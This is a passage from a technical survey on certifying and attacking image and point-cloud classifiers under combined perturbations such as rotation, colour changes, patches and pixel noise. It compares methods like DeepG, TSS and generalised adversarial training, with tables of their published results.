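A certificate for pixel noise covers a ball around one image. If the attacker can also rotate the image, the proof has to cover a ball around each of infinitely many rotated copies. Even a small rotation can change many pixels by a large amount, so enlarging the ball around the original doesn't help. A proof can instead bound each pixel over a range of angles, or check a finite number of angles and bound how much the image changes between them. If the classifier's output doesn't depend on the rotation, a noise certificate may be enough.

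### Bounds on each rotated pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) bounds every pixel and passes the bounds to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network labels every image within them correctly. Earlier work used an interval for each pixel, from its lowest to its highest possible value. Intervals discard the connection between pixels. Suppose that, as an edge moves, one pixel has the value 1 − t and its neighbour t. Their sum is always 1, but with intervals the verifier must also allow for both being 0.

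Balunović and colleagues keep the connection by using bounds that are linear in the angle φ. In their example, one pixel of an MNIST digit falls from 0.98 to 0.44 as φ rises from 0.1 to 0.7 radians (about 6° to 40°). Their system, DeepG, finds a lower bound in three steps:

1. It samples some angles and finds the line that fits most closely while staying at or below the pixel's value at each of them. Five samples give 1.07 − 0.90φ.
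2. This line may be too high between the samples. At φ = 0 it is above 1, which no pixel value can exceed. DeepG therefore limits the error by dividing the range into pieces. For each piece, it takes the error at the centre and adds the most by which the error could grow towards the ends, using a proven bound on the slope. It keeps subdividing the pieces with the highest limits. Here the final limit is 0.10.
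3. It lowers the line by this amount. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a valid lower bound at every angle from 0° to 45°.

The upper bound works the same way. The table gives results for networks that Balunović and colleagues trained on both the geometric changes and l_inf noise. Each row starts from 100 test images, and the certified rates are percentages of the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

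| Data set | Changes | Accuracy, no attack | Certified, intervals | Certified, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation ±30° | 99.1 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST | shifts ±2 pixels | 99.1 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| MNIST | rotation ±5°, scaling ±5%, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | rotation ±10°, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.01 | 87.7 | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 71.2 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
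| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 68.5 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

In the third row, 100 random transformations of each image produced no errors, yet DeepG certified only a third of the images. Much of the difference probably comes from loose bounds, although random sampling is a weak attack and may have missed some errors.

### Adding l_inf noise to the bounds

The main experiments of Balunović and colleagues combine geometric changes with brightness and contrast, but not with pixel noise. Adding it to the bounds would be simple. If a rotated pixel lies between l(φ) and u(φ), then after l_inf noise of radius ε it lies between l(φ) − ε and u(φ) + ε. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound in the example becomes 0.87 − 0.90φ. If the verifier succeeds with these wider bounds, the network is robust to full-budget composition.

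Pixel noise of radius ε widens the gap between the bounds by 2ε at every pixel. For rotations of ±2° with scaling of ±5%, Balunović and colleagues certified 96.5% of images when the average gap was 0.010, but only 54.8% with cruder bounds that had an average gap of 0.032. Noise with a radius of 0.011 would also widen the gap from 0.010 to 0.032, and a radius of 8/255 would add 0.063. So the certified rate would probably fall steeply even at small noise budgets.

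Training on noise also helps with geometric certificates. For shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, training on shifted images gave a certified rate of 46.5%, and adding l_inf adversarial training raised it to 77.0%. Balunović and colleagues explain that loose bounds affect the network in the same way as pixel noise.

The bounds can also describe a shared budget, although this extension is this reference's own. If β scales the maximum angle, an attacker who rotates the image by φ has a noise radius of at most ε(1 − φ/φ_max) left. In the example, with φ_max = 45° and ε = 0.1, the lower bound becomes about 0.87 − 0.77φ. This is still a straight line, so the verifier can use it as before, but negative angles need a separate line. The bound allows for the full noise radius at 0° and equals the bound without noise at 45°.

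### Randomized smoothing at sampled angles

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over randomly changed copies of it. TSS stands for "transformation-specific smoothing", because the random changes depend on the attack.

Some attacks are easy to handle because applying the change twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. For example, raising the brightness by 0.1 and then by 0.2 raises it by 0.3. TSS classifies copies with random brightness shifts to certify a range of brightness. Li and colleagues treat whole-pixel translations the same way, filling the gap at the edge with a mirror image. But ordinary mirroring doesn't quite have this property. Moving a row of pixels a, b, c, d one step to the right and then one step back gives a, b, c, c. Circular shifts have the property exactly, so the certificates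 for translation depend on how the code handles the edges.

Rotation lacks the property as well. Turning an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 30° once, because each turn interpolates the pixels. For rotation, TSS therefore adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B an upper bound for any other label. No perturbation with an l_2 size below

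R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. If p_B = 1 − p_A, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

To certify a range of angles, TSS proceeds as follows:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles and rotate the image by each of them.
2. Classify noisy copies of each rotated image. If the label is always correct, take the smallest R among the N images.
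3. Find an upper bound M on the l_2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one.
4. If M is below R, every rotation in the range gets the correct label.

Step 3 uses a second, finer grid of angles. TSS computes the distance at each point on this grid and adds an allowance for how fast the squared distance can grow between points. This doesn't involve the network, so a fine grid takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles with 200 finer points in each interval, and the calculation took under two seconds per image on average. They blacken everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image to avoid sudden jumps when corners enter or leave the frame.

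### One radius for rotation and noise

If the attacker also adds l_2 noise of size r after the rotation, the result is at most M + r away from a sampled image, by the triangle inequality. The certificate therefore holds if R exceeds M + r. For brightness changes of up to b₀, TSS also gives the noisy copies random brightness shifts with standard deviation σ_b. The condition that Li and colleagues prove for all three changes together is

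R > √((M + r)² + (σ·b₀/σ_b)²).

For example, their settings for rotations of ±30° on CIFAR-10 were σ = 0.05, σ_b = 0.2, b₀ = 0.2 and r = 0.05. Suppose M = 0.04 for some image and p_B = 1 − p_A.

| Attack | Calculation | Radius needed | p_A needed at every sampled angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.04 | 0.040 | 78.8% |
| Rotation and brightness | √(0.04² + 0.05²) | 0.064 | 90.0% |
| Rotation and noise | 0.04 + 0.05 | 0.090 | 96.4% |
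| All three | √(0.09² + 0.05²) | 0.103 | 98.0% |

If p_A is 97% at the worst angle, R is 0.094, so the certificate covers rotation with noise but not all three changes. Sampling more angles would lower M and might extend the certificate to all three, but it takes more computation.

This rule certifies full-budget composition, since it allows the full noise radius r with every rotation. Rowe and colleagues defined the same order of attack, but with l_inf noise instead of l_2 noise. Under a shared budget, the radius needed would fall from M + r near 0° to M at the largest angle.

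### Certified accuracy

The next table gives the certified accuracies that Li and colleagues report, as percentages of 500 test images. ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. "Brightness" allows changes of ±20% (±10% in the second row), and "noise" is l_2 noise of size 0.05. The last column gives the accuracy without an attack of the classifier used for all three changes.

| Data set | Rotation limit | Rotation | With brightness | With brightness and noise | No attack |
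|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50° | 97.4 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 70.6 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6 | 61.4 | 55.2 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 45.8 |

For scaling of ±30% combined with brightness changes of ±30%, the corresponding three certified accuracies are 58.8%, 54.2% and 51.2% on CIFAR-10, and 26.4%, 23.4% and 22.6% on ImageNet.

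Adding noise to a rotation of ±30° and a brightness change lowers certified accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.2 on ImageNet. Based on the formula, this is probably because attack noise of 0.05 is equal to the smoothing noise σ on CIFAR-10 but only a tenth of it on ImageNet, where σ = 0.5. But a large σ makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1.0 lowered accuracy without an attack from 55.6% to 46.2% and then to 32.2%. Certified accuracy for rotations rose from 9.8% to 30.4% and then fell to 20.0%.

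Certificates can also bound how much a combination of perturbations lowers accuracy. In the third row, the strongest attack with rotation and brightness left 68.2% accuracy. Certified accuracy on the same images with the noise added is 55.2%, so the noise can lower accuracy by at most 13 more points. The attacks that Li and colleagues ran lowered it by about 4 points, to 64.0%.

However, these certificates cover only very faint noise. Noise with an l_2 size of 0.05, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.0009, about a quarter of one colour step. Covering all l_inf noise of radius 8/255 would require r = 1.74. With σ = 0.05 and 10,000 noisy copies per angle, R can't exceed about 0.16, even if every copy gets the right label. Li and colleagues also don't certify rotations, shifts and noise together, so their results don't cover the RT mixtures in the earlier experiments.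 One could repeat the procedure for each of the 49 whole-pixel shifts within ±3 pixels, but that would take 49 times as much computation. The certificates already take an average of 520 seconds per image for all three changes at ±30° on CIFAR-10, and almost an hour on ImageNet.

For rotations alone, TSS certifies more images than DeepG. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report that TSS certifies 70.6% of images at ±10° and 63.6% at ±30°, compared with 62.5% and 10.6% for DeepG. (The earlier table gives DeepG's ±10° result as 87.8% because it counts only the 71.2% of images that the network classifies correctly.) But DeepG proves its result with certainty for the network itself, while TSS gives a statistical guarantee for a smoothed classifier, which must run the network many times for each prediction.

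These accuracies date from 2019 to 2021, and newer methods may certify more. Some recent work on geometric changes searches for the worst case without proving that it has found it. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* looks for the camera angle and contrast that cause the largest error in an aircraft landing system. The search repeatedly divides the range of angles and contrasts into rectangles, and within ten rounds it discards over 80% of the range. It is guaranteed to find the worst case only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, because it has no proven bound on how fast the error can change. DeepG bounds how fast its pixel values can change, so its limits on those values are valid no matter when its search stops.

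### When noise robustness alone is enough

Suppose that a classifier f is exactly invariant to a group of invertible linear changes T, which means that f(Tz) = f(z) for every input z. If the attacker first applies T and then adds noise δ, we can rewrite the result as

Tx + δ = T(x + T⁻¹δ), and therefore f(Tx + δ) = f(x + T⁻¹δ).

The combined attack has the same effect as adding the noise T⁻¹δ to the original input. If T⁻¹ never makes the noise larger, a certificate for noise alone also covers full-budget composition. The union, shared-budget and full-budget adversaries then all have the same error rate as noise alone. If the attacker adds the noise first, f(T(x + δ)) = f(x + δ) regardless of how T changes the size of the noise.

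If an attack adds the noise last, the certificate may need a larger radius. The table shows the largest factor by which T⁻¹ can increase the noise in each norm.

| Change T | l_1 | l_2 | l_inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotating coordinates in a plane | √2 | 1 | √2 |
| Rotating coordinates in three dimensions | √3 | 1 | √3 |
| Shrinking all coordinates by half | 2 | 2 | 2 |

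For example, noise that moves a point by (0.1, 0.1) has an l_inf size of 0.1. After a 45° rotation, the same movement can become (0.141, 0), whose l_inf size is √2 times as large.

A linear classifier with equal weights on all the positions within reach of a swap is invariant in this sense, so Theorem 4 doesn't apply to it. But invariance doesn't make a classifier robust to noise and can make it less robust, as in the dot example of Singla and colleagues.

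### Point clouds

A point cloud describes an object as a list of points on its surface, such as the measurements from a laser scanner. Rotating the cloud multiplies each point's coordinates by the same matrix, with no interpolation or cropping, and shifting it adds the same vector to every point. A classifier can therefore be exactly invariant to both.

Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, tested this with invariant versions of two standard networks, PointNet and DGCNN. They used ModelNet40, which contains 3D models of objects in 40 categories, and a version of MNIST that represents digits as points in a plane. They compared ordinary "black-box" smoothing certificates, which ignore the invariance, with "gray-box" certificates, which use it.

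Gaussian smoothing preserves invariance to rotation because rotated Gaussian noise has the same distribution as the original noise. The argument above therefore applies to the smoothed classifier, and only the added l_2 noise has to fit within the certified radius.

In a hypothetical cloud of 100 points in a plane, each 0.5 from the centre, the coordinates have a total l_2 norm of 5, and a rotation by θ moves the cloud by an l_2 distance of 10·sin(θ/2). With σ = 0.15 and p_A = 99%, the certified radius is 0.35. A black-box certificate therefore covers rotations only up to about 4°, and at that limit it leaves no room for noise. A rotation by 30° moves the cloud by 2.6, far outside the radius. With a gray-box certificate, an attacker who rotates the cloud by any angle still needs noise of at least 0.35 to change the prediction.

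Schuchardt and Günnemann's experiments support this. The black-box method could not certify large angles, whereas the gray-box certificates hardly changed with the angle. Invariance to shifts also raised certified accuracy and extended it to larger perturbations, even for attacks without rotation. This makes sense because part of any noise moves all the points in the same direction. If noise moves each of the 100 points 0.03 to the right, it has an l_2 size of 0.3 but no effect on a classifier that is invariant to shifts.

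### Why image rotations don't meet the condition

A few changes to images, such as circular shifts, mirror images and quarter turns of a square image, rearrange the pixels exactly, but ordinary rotations and shifts do not.

One problem is interpolation. Shifting the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right by averaging neighbours gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Shifting it back the same way gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, a blurred version of the original. So the opposite shift is not the inverse T⁻¹ that the argument needs.

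The true inverse of a geometric change can make noise much larger. Suppose the attacker shifts a row of 28 pixels by half a pixel, with black beyond the edge, and then adds noise that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. To get the same result by adding noise before the shift, the attacker would need alternating noise whose magnitude grows by 0.2 with each pixel, reaching 5.6 at the end of the row. A certificate for noise of radius 0.1 around the original image therefore doesn't cover this attack, even if the classifier is invariant to the shift.

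The other reason is that an ordinary shift crops the image, and no inverse can recover the pixels pushed out of the frame. A classifier that was exactly invariant to such shifts on all inputs would be useless. Ten shifts of 3 pixels push a 28-pixel-wide image completely out of the frame, so the classifier would have to give every image the same label as a black one. On MNIST, cropping matters less for small shifts because most digits have a blank border. Moving such a digit by up to 3 whole pixels is the same as a circular shift, so a classifier that is invariant to circular shifts would not change its prediction.

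For rotated photographs, a proof has to establish robustness to noise around every rotated copy, as TSS does for small l_2 noise. Proving robustness to noise around the original image and correct labels for all the rotated copies is not enough. The union-trained CIFAR-10 network of Rowe and colleagues classified many images correctly under either attack alone but misclassified them when the attacker added noise to a rotated copy.

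## Attacks that combine more than two perturbation types

An attacker who can change an image's colours, brightness and angle as well as add pixel noise has many more combinations to choose from. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combined six types of change on the same image. Five are "semantic" changes, which can alter every pixel greatly but leave the content recognisable.

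| Change | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | turns all colours by the same angle on the colour wheel | ±180° |
| Saturation | multiplies the strength of the colours | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | adds the same amount to every pixel value | ±0.2 |
| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turns the image about its centre | ±10° |
| l_inf noise | changes each pixel value separately | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

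The attacker may use the full range of every type at once, so this is full-budget composition with six types instead of two. The hue range covers the whole colour wheel. Turning a red car blue doesn't change its correct label in CIFAR-10, but a similar change to a traffic light would change its meaning.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9, and the attacker raises the brightness by 0.2 and uses noise to lower this pixel by 0.03. If pixel values had no limits, the result would be 1.07 in either order. But values above 1 are clipped to 1:

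- Brightness first: 0.9 becomes 1.1, which clipping reduces to 1. The noise then lowers it to 0.97.
- Noise first: 0.9 becomes 0.87, then 1.07, which clipping reduces to 1. The noise has no effect on the final image.

Interpolation can also erase noise. On a row of grey pixels that all equal 0.5, noise that alternates between +0.03 and −0.03 gives 0.53, 0.47, 0.53 and so on. A half-pixel shift then averages each pair of neighbours and returns every pixel to 0.5. If the attacker shifts the row before adding the noise, all of the noise remains.

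The order of some changes affects the result even without clipping or interpolation. Reducing the contrast to 0.7 and then adding 0.2 turns a pixel value x into 0.7x + 0.2, while the reverse order gives 0.7x + 0.14. The difference of 0.06 is about 15 colour steps, nearly twice the noise budget on CIFAR-10.

Hsiung and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet by pairing l_inf noise with each semantic change in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each attack caused a model to misclassify. "GAT" is their training method, described below.

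| Semantic change | l_inf-trained, noise last | l_inf-trained, noise first | GAT, noise last | GAT, noise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3 | 64.6 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Saturation | 52.4 | 49.1 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| Rotation | 60.6 | 52.5 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 50.9 | 59.7 | 57.2 |
| Contrast | 58.2 | 48.8 | 64.2 | 57.6 |

Noise does more damage when it comes last, except after a hue change on the GAT network, where the order makes no real difference. Clipping and interpolation probably explain part of this. The search method also makes noise more effective at the end because it fits each change to the current image, so noise applied first is fitted to an image that the next step will alter. Raising the contrast afterwards could amplify the noise by up to 30%, but this was evidently too little to matter in these tests.

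### Searching for the worst order

Six changes can follow one another in 720 orders. Hsiung and colleagues search for a damaging order with gradients:

1. Set up a square table of weights, with a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each type of change. Every row and every column adds up to 1.
2. Apply the changes in the current order. For each one, take ten gradient steps towards a higher loss (2.5° per step for rotation), keep the setting within its limits, then fix it and move on to the next change.
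3. Stop if the network misclassifies the image.
4. Otherwise, build a surrogate image. At each place in the sequence, apply all six changes separately to the current image and average the six results, using the weights in that row.
5. Compute how the loss on the surrogate depends on each weight, add this gradient to the table, and take the exponential of every entry. Then rescale the rows and columns in turn until they add up to about 1 again.
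6. Give each change exactly one place, so that the chosen entries have the largest possible total weight. Repeat from step 2, for up to five rounds.

With only rotation and noise, for example, all four weights might start at 0.5. If the gradient is 0.4 for "rotation first" and "noise second" and zero for the other two entries, the exponentials of the updated weights are 2.46 for the first pair and 1.65 for the second. Rescaling turns these into 0.60 and 0.40, so the next round applies rotation first.

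The surrogate is a blend of differently altered images, so its gradient may not point to the worst order for real images. Still, with the five semantic changes, the search reduced an l_inf-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 21.3%, compared with 31.5% for random orders. The published pseudocode gives random orders the same number of rounds, so if the experiments followed it, extra attempts don't explain the gap. Testing all 120 orders on a small sample would show how close the search comes to the worst one.

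The search fixes each setting without accounting for the changes that follow, a weakness it shares with the attack of Rowe and colleagues, which picks a rotation before considering the noise. Hsiung and colleagues also tried optimising all the settings together, but this broke fewer images, 72.0% instead of 95.8% for the l_inf-trained network under all six changes. A perfect joint search would do at least as well as the sequential one, because it could choose the same settings, so the joint search must have missed many successful combinations. The sequential search may have missed some too. It also looks for rotations by following gradients, which worked badly for Engstrom and colleagues.

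A grid search would avoid the problems with gradients, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of perturbation types. Ten values for each of five types make 100,000 combinations for a single order, while the gradient search takes about 250 steps (five types × ten steps × five starting points). In a comparison where the order was fixed, the gradient search caused more images to be misclassified than the grids that Hsiung and colleagues tried.

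### Generalised adversarial training

Their defence, generalised adversarial training (GAT), is adversarial training with the composite attack. It applies all six changes to every batch of images, with seven gradient steps for each change. One version of GAT applies the changes in a random order, and the other searches for an order. Both start from a network that already withstands l_inf noise, because training from scratch proved unstable.

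The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. The combined attacks use searched orders.

| Training | No attack | l_inf noise alone | Five semantic changes | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| l_inf noise | 87.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| GAT, random order | 82.3 | 38.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| GAT, searched order | 82.1 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

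Training on l_inf noise halved the network's accuracy against the five semantic changes. GAT raised this accuracy well above the level reached by ordinary training, but lowered accuracy against noise alone by 7 to 10 points. Searching for the order of the changes during training raised accuracy against all six changes by 3 points and increased the training time from 16 to 28 hours on eight graphics processors.

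GAT's accuracy comes from training on damaging settings, not just on varied images. Hsiung and colleagues also generated training images with random semantic changes and ran noise-based adversarial training on them. With a larger network, the best accuracy from this approach was 47.5% against the five semantic changes and 9.8% against all six. GAT reached 66.7% and 21.9%.

As in the earlier test for noise and rotations, if a combined attack breaks more images than the single attacks do in total, it must have broken some that no single attack breaks. The next table gives the percentage of images that each attack breaks, out of those that each network classifies correctly without an attack.

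| Training | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Brightness | Contrast | Sum | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.4 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 28.7 | 53.6 |
| l_inf noise | 19.3 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 51.3 | 75.5 |
| GAT, searched order | 2.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 14.9 | 18.8 |

The first two networks classified at least 24% of the images correctly under each change alone but misclassified them under the combination. For the GAT network, the figure is at least 4%. These figures assume that the search for single attacks was as thorough as the search for combined ones. That is doubtful for rotation, but a weak search is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points.

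On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the perturbations one at a time. Accuracies are in per cent, and each column's perturbations include all those in the columns to its left.

| Training | No attack | Hue | + saturation | + rotation | + brightness | + contrast | + l_inf noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| GAT, random order | 60.0 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 44.5 | 42.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

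The five semantic changes together lower GAT's accuracy by 21 points, and adding noise lowers it by another 27. Noise alone reduces its accuracy to 20.9%, so most of its remaining weakness is to noise.

Hsiung and colleagues also argue that tests with l_p noise alone give a misleading ranking of defences. Among the ten best CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, they report a rank correlation of only 0.36 to 0.38 between accuracy under AutoAttack and under the composite attack. The correlation between the random-order and searched-order versions of the composite attack was even lower, at 0.16. With ten networks of similar strength, much of this disagreement could be due to chance.

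### Chaining algorithms instead of changes

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same name for a different idea. It chains attack algorithms, each starting from the image the previous one produced. One chain runs a single large gradient step, then projected gradient descent, then a third algorithm with a different loss function. All three add l_inf noise, so the chain combines three ways of searching for the same type of perturbation.

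The noise from several algorithms could add up to more than the budget, so between steps the method measures the total change from the original image and, if it is too large, clips or shrinks it back into the l_p ball. The combined perturbation therefore stays within the original perturbation set, however long the chain. A network that fails against such a chain has a weakness to plain l_inf noise that other searches may have missed.

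Mao and colleagues search for chains of attacks, choosing an algorithm, one of eight strengths and one of eight numbers of iterations for each step. With six l_inf algorithms and the option of doing nothing, a chain of three has (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, possibilities. They use a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombines and alters the best chains so far, favouring those that cause many images to be misclassified with few gradient computations. They report attacks that are stronger than ten earlier methods on eleven defences and six times as fast as AutoAttack.

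They also search for "unrestricted" chains from a pool that includes 17 image corruptions and a spatial attack. These chains combine perturbation types but have no shared budget. In one example, a spatial attack followed by a gradient step gave an error rate 26% higher than taking the better of the two attacks for each image. The chain applies both attacks to each image, while the baseline counts only one, so the difference may come from the greater total change.

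### Four changes to traffic signs, each reduced

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, combined four types of change on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. When they tested each type alone, the limits were:

- Blur: each pixel becomes a weighted average of the 5 by 5 block around it. The weights start at 0.04 each, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.025.
- Patch: the attacker chooses the contents of a 7 by 7 square in the middle of the 32 by 32 image.
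- Flow: every pixel moves by up to 1.2 pixels along each axis, with smoothing to keep the distortion natural.
- Noise: l_inf noise of radius 24/255.

For the combined attack, the paper reduces the size of each change to keep the signs recognisable. It does not report the reduced sizes, so nobody can use it to reproduce the attack or work out the total budget.

Their defence, NAPPure, is a form of purification, which tries to undo an attack before the image reaches the classifier. It searches for an original image and a set of small changes that, when applied to the original, reproduce the attacked image. The original also has to be plausible according to a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise). The method is given the four types of change in advance but not their settings. A second version, NAPPure-joint, also gives each change a weight between 0 and 1, so it can ignore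 changes that the attacker barely used.

The baselines are an undefended classifier and two purification methods designed for added noise, LM and DiffPure. The table gives accuracies in per cent on 512 test images. For comparison, the first column shows the flow attack alone at its full size.

| Defence | Flow alone, full size | All four, reduced sizes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 12.7 |
| LM | 8.8 | 15.8 |
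| DiffPure | 21.9 | 30.0 |
| NAPPure | 51.4 | 37.1 |
| NAPPure-joint | 37.4 | 54.5 |

NAPPure-joint does best against the combined attack by a wide margin. But a strong attack on purification is hard to find because purification runs up to 500 optimisation steps that involve random noise, so the true accuracies could be much lower than the measured ones. The comparison also leaves out adversarial training, which Nan and colleagues tested only against single perturbations.

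The reduced sizes do not amount to a shared budget. An adversary with a shared budget could use all of it on flow, which leaves the undefended classifier with 1.6% accuracy, but the combined attack left it with 12.7%. The reduced sizes are at most one fixed split of a shared budget, and whether they are even that depends on the missing numbers. Four changes at a quarter of their limits would fit within the budget, while four at half their limits would use twice as much.

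For blur, a fraction of the budget has no obvious meaning. Even if the attacker cannot change the blur weights at all, all 25 stay at 0.04 and the image is still heavily blurred. A shared budget would need a different scale for blur, on which zero leaves the image unchanged.

### Patches and noise for object detectors

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that wrote *TSS*, trained object detectors on two changes at once in *PBCAT*. An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it, so its results are given as AP50 rather than classification accuracy. AP50 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%.

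During training, the code places a square patch at a random position in about half of the objects' bounding boxes. In a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the patch measures 40 by 40. The code divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to changes. The attack can change pixel values in those squares by up to 64/255. It also adds l_inf noise of radius 4/255 to the whole picture. Each change has its own full budget, so a pixel in those squares can change by up to 68/255.

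The tests use three other attacks that hide people from detectors, one with a patch and two with different kinds of clothing that have adversarial patterns. All rows are for the same type of detector.

| Training | Patch | Patterned clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
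| Selected parts of patches, and noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

A second table in the paper gives 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the same method. Patches alone gave almost no protection against the clothing. Whole patches with noise did worse than noise alone on both kinds of clothing. When the code kept a random half of each patch's small squares, the score rose to 47.0 against camouflage clothing, better than noise alone, but fell to 14.2 against patterned clothing. The combination beat noise alone on both kinds only when the code selected the most sensitive squares.

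None of these tests combines a patch with noise. They show that training on a combination can protect a detector against new single attacks, but they don't measure robustness to the combination. The training method carries over to classifiers more easily than the scores do because it needs only a loss and its gradient, though a classifier has no boxes to show where the patches should go. It is an open question whether the method would protect a classifier as well.

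Training on several full budgets from the start may be too hard for both detectors and classifiers. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the patches, the scores fell from 78.3 to 63.4 against patches and from 50.8 to 24.6 against patterned clothing. They suspect that large patches destroy too much information about the object. GAT was unstable without a robust network to start from, and on CIFAR-10 the network that Rowe and colleagues trained only on compositions did worse than one trained on single attacks as well.

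### How large the total change becomes

When each perturbation type has its full budget, adding a type lets the attacker make a larger total change. Under the limits used by Hsiung and colleagues, raising the contrast takes a pixel from 0.6 to 0.78, adding brightness then takes it to 0.98, and adding noise takes it to 1. If k types each reduce a classifier's margin by up to D and the losses add up, the attacker can reduce the margin by up to kD. A classifier could therefore fail against six combined types simply because they allow a larger total change than one.

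With k perturbation types, a shared budget gives each type a fraction β_i of its full budget, where β_1 + … + β_k = 1. If each type's loss is proportional to its budget, the total loss is at most D for any split, however many types there are. But if most of a type's loss comes from a small part of its budget, the total grows with the number of types. For instance, suppose that a fraction β of each budget causes a loss of √β·D. An even split among four types then causes a total loss of 4 × D/2 = 2D, and an even split among k types causes a loss of √k·D.

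An even split also allows only small changes of most types. Among the six types above, it would limit rotations to 1.7°, brightness changes to 0.03 and noise to 1.3/255 on CIFAR-10, but would still allow hue changes of 30°. Whether this is fair depends on how large a hue change is equivalent to a degree of rotation, which no study here measures. Equating changes by the harm they do wouldn't give a single answer, because the harm depends on the network. At full budget, hue changes cause seven times as many misclassifications as saturation changes on the l_inf-trained CIFAR-10 network, but only slightly more on the GAT network.

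The chains of l_p attacks avoid this problem because every step adds the same kind of noise, and one radius limits the total. A single radius wouldn't work for hue or rotation, since both can change pixel values by much more than any usual noise budget allows and still leave the image recognizable to a person.

Several tempting comparisons are therefore invalid:

- NAPPure-joint's 54.5% against four changes doesn't make it more robust than GAT, with 21.8% against six. The data, the types of change and the budgets all differ.
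- NAPPure-joint's higher accuracy against four changes than against flow alone doesn't mean that combining changes makes an attack weaker. The flow in the combined attack was smaller.
- GAT's 66.6% against five semantic changes can't be set beside the 35.3% of Rowe and colleagues' alternating network. Their attack included noise, and rotations three times as large.
- The fall from 38.9% to 11.8% when noise joins the semantic changes on ImageNet doesn't measure the effect of mixing, because the attacker's total budget also grew.
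- A detector's AP50 can't be compared with any classifier's accuracy.

Comparisons between defences are sounder when the defences face the same attack with the same limits on the same images, as the GAT and l_inf-trained networks did. Even then, a stronger search or different limits may change the ranking.
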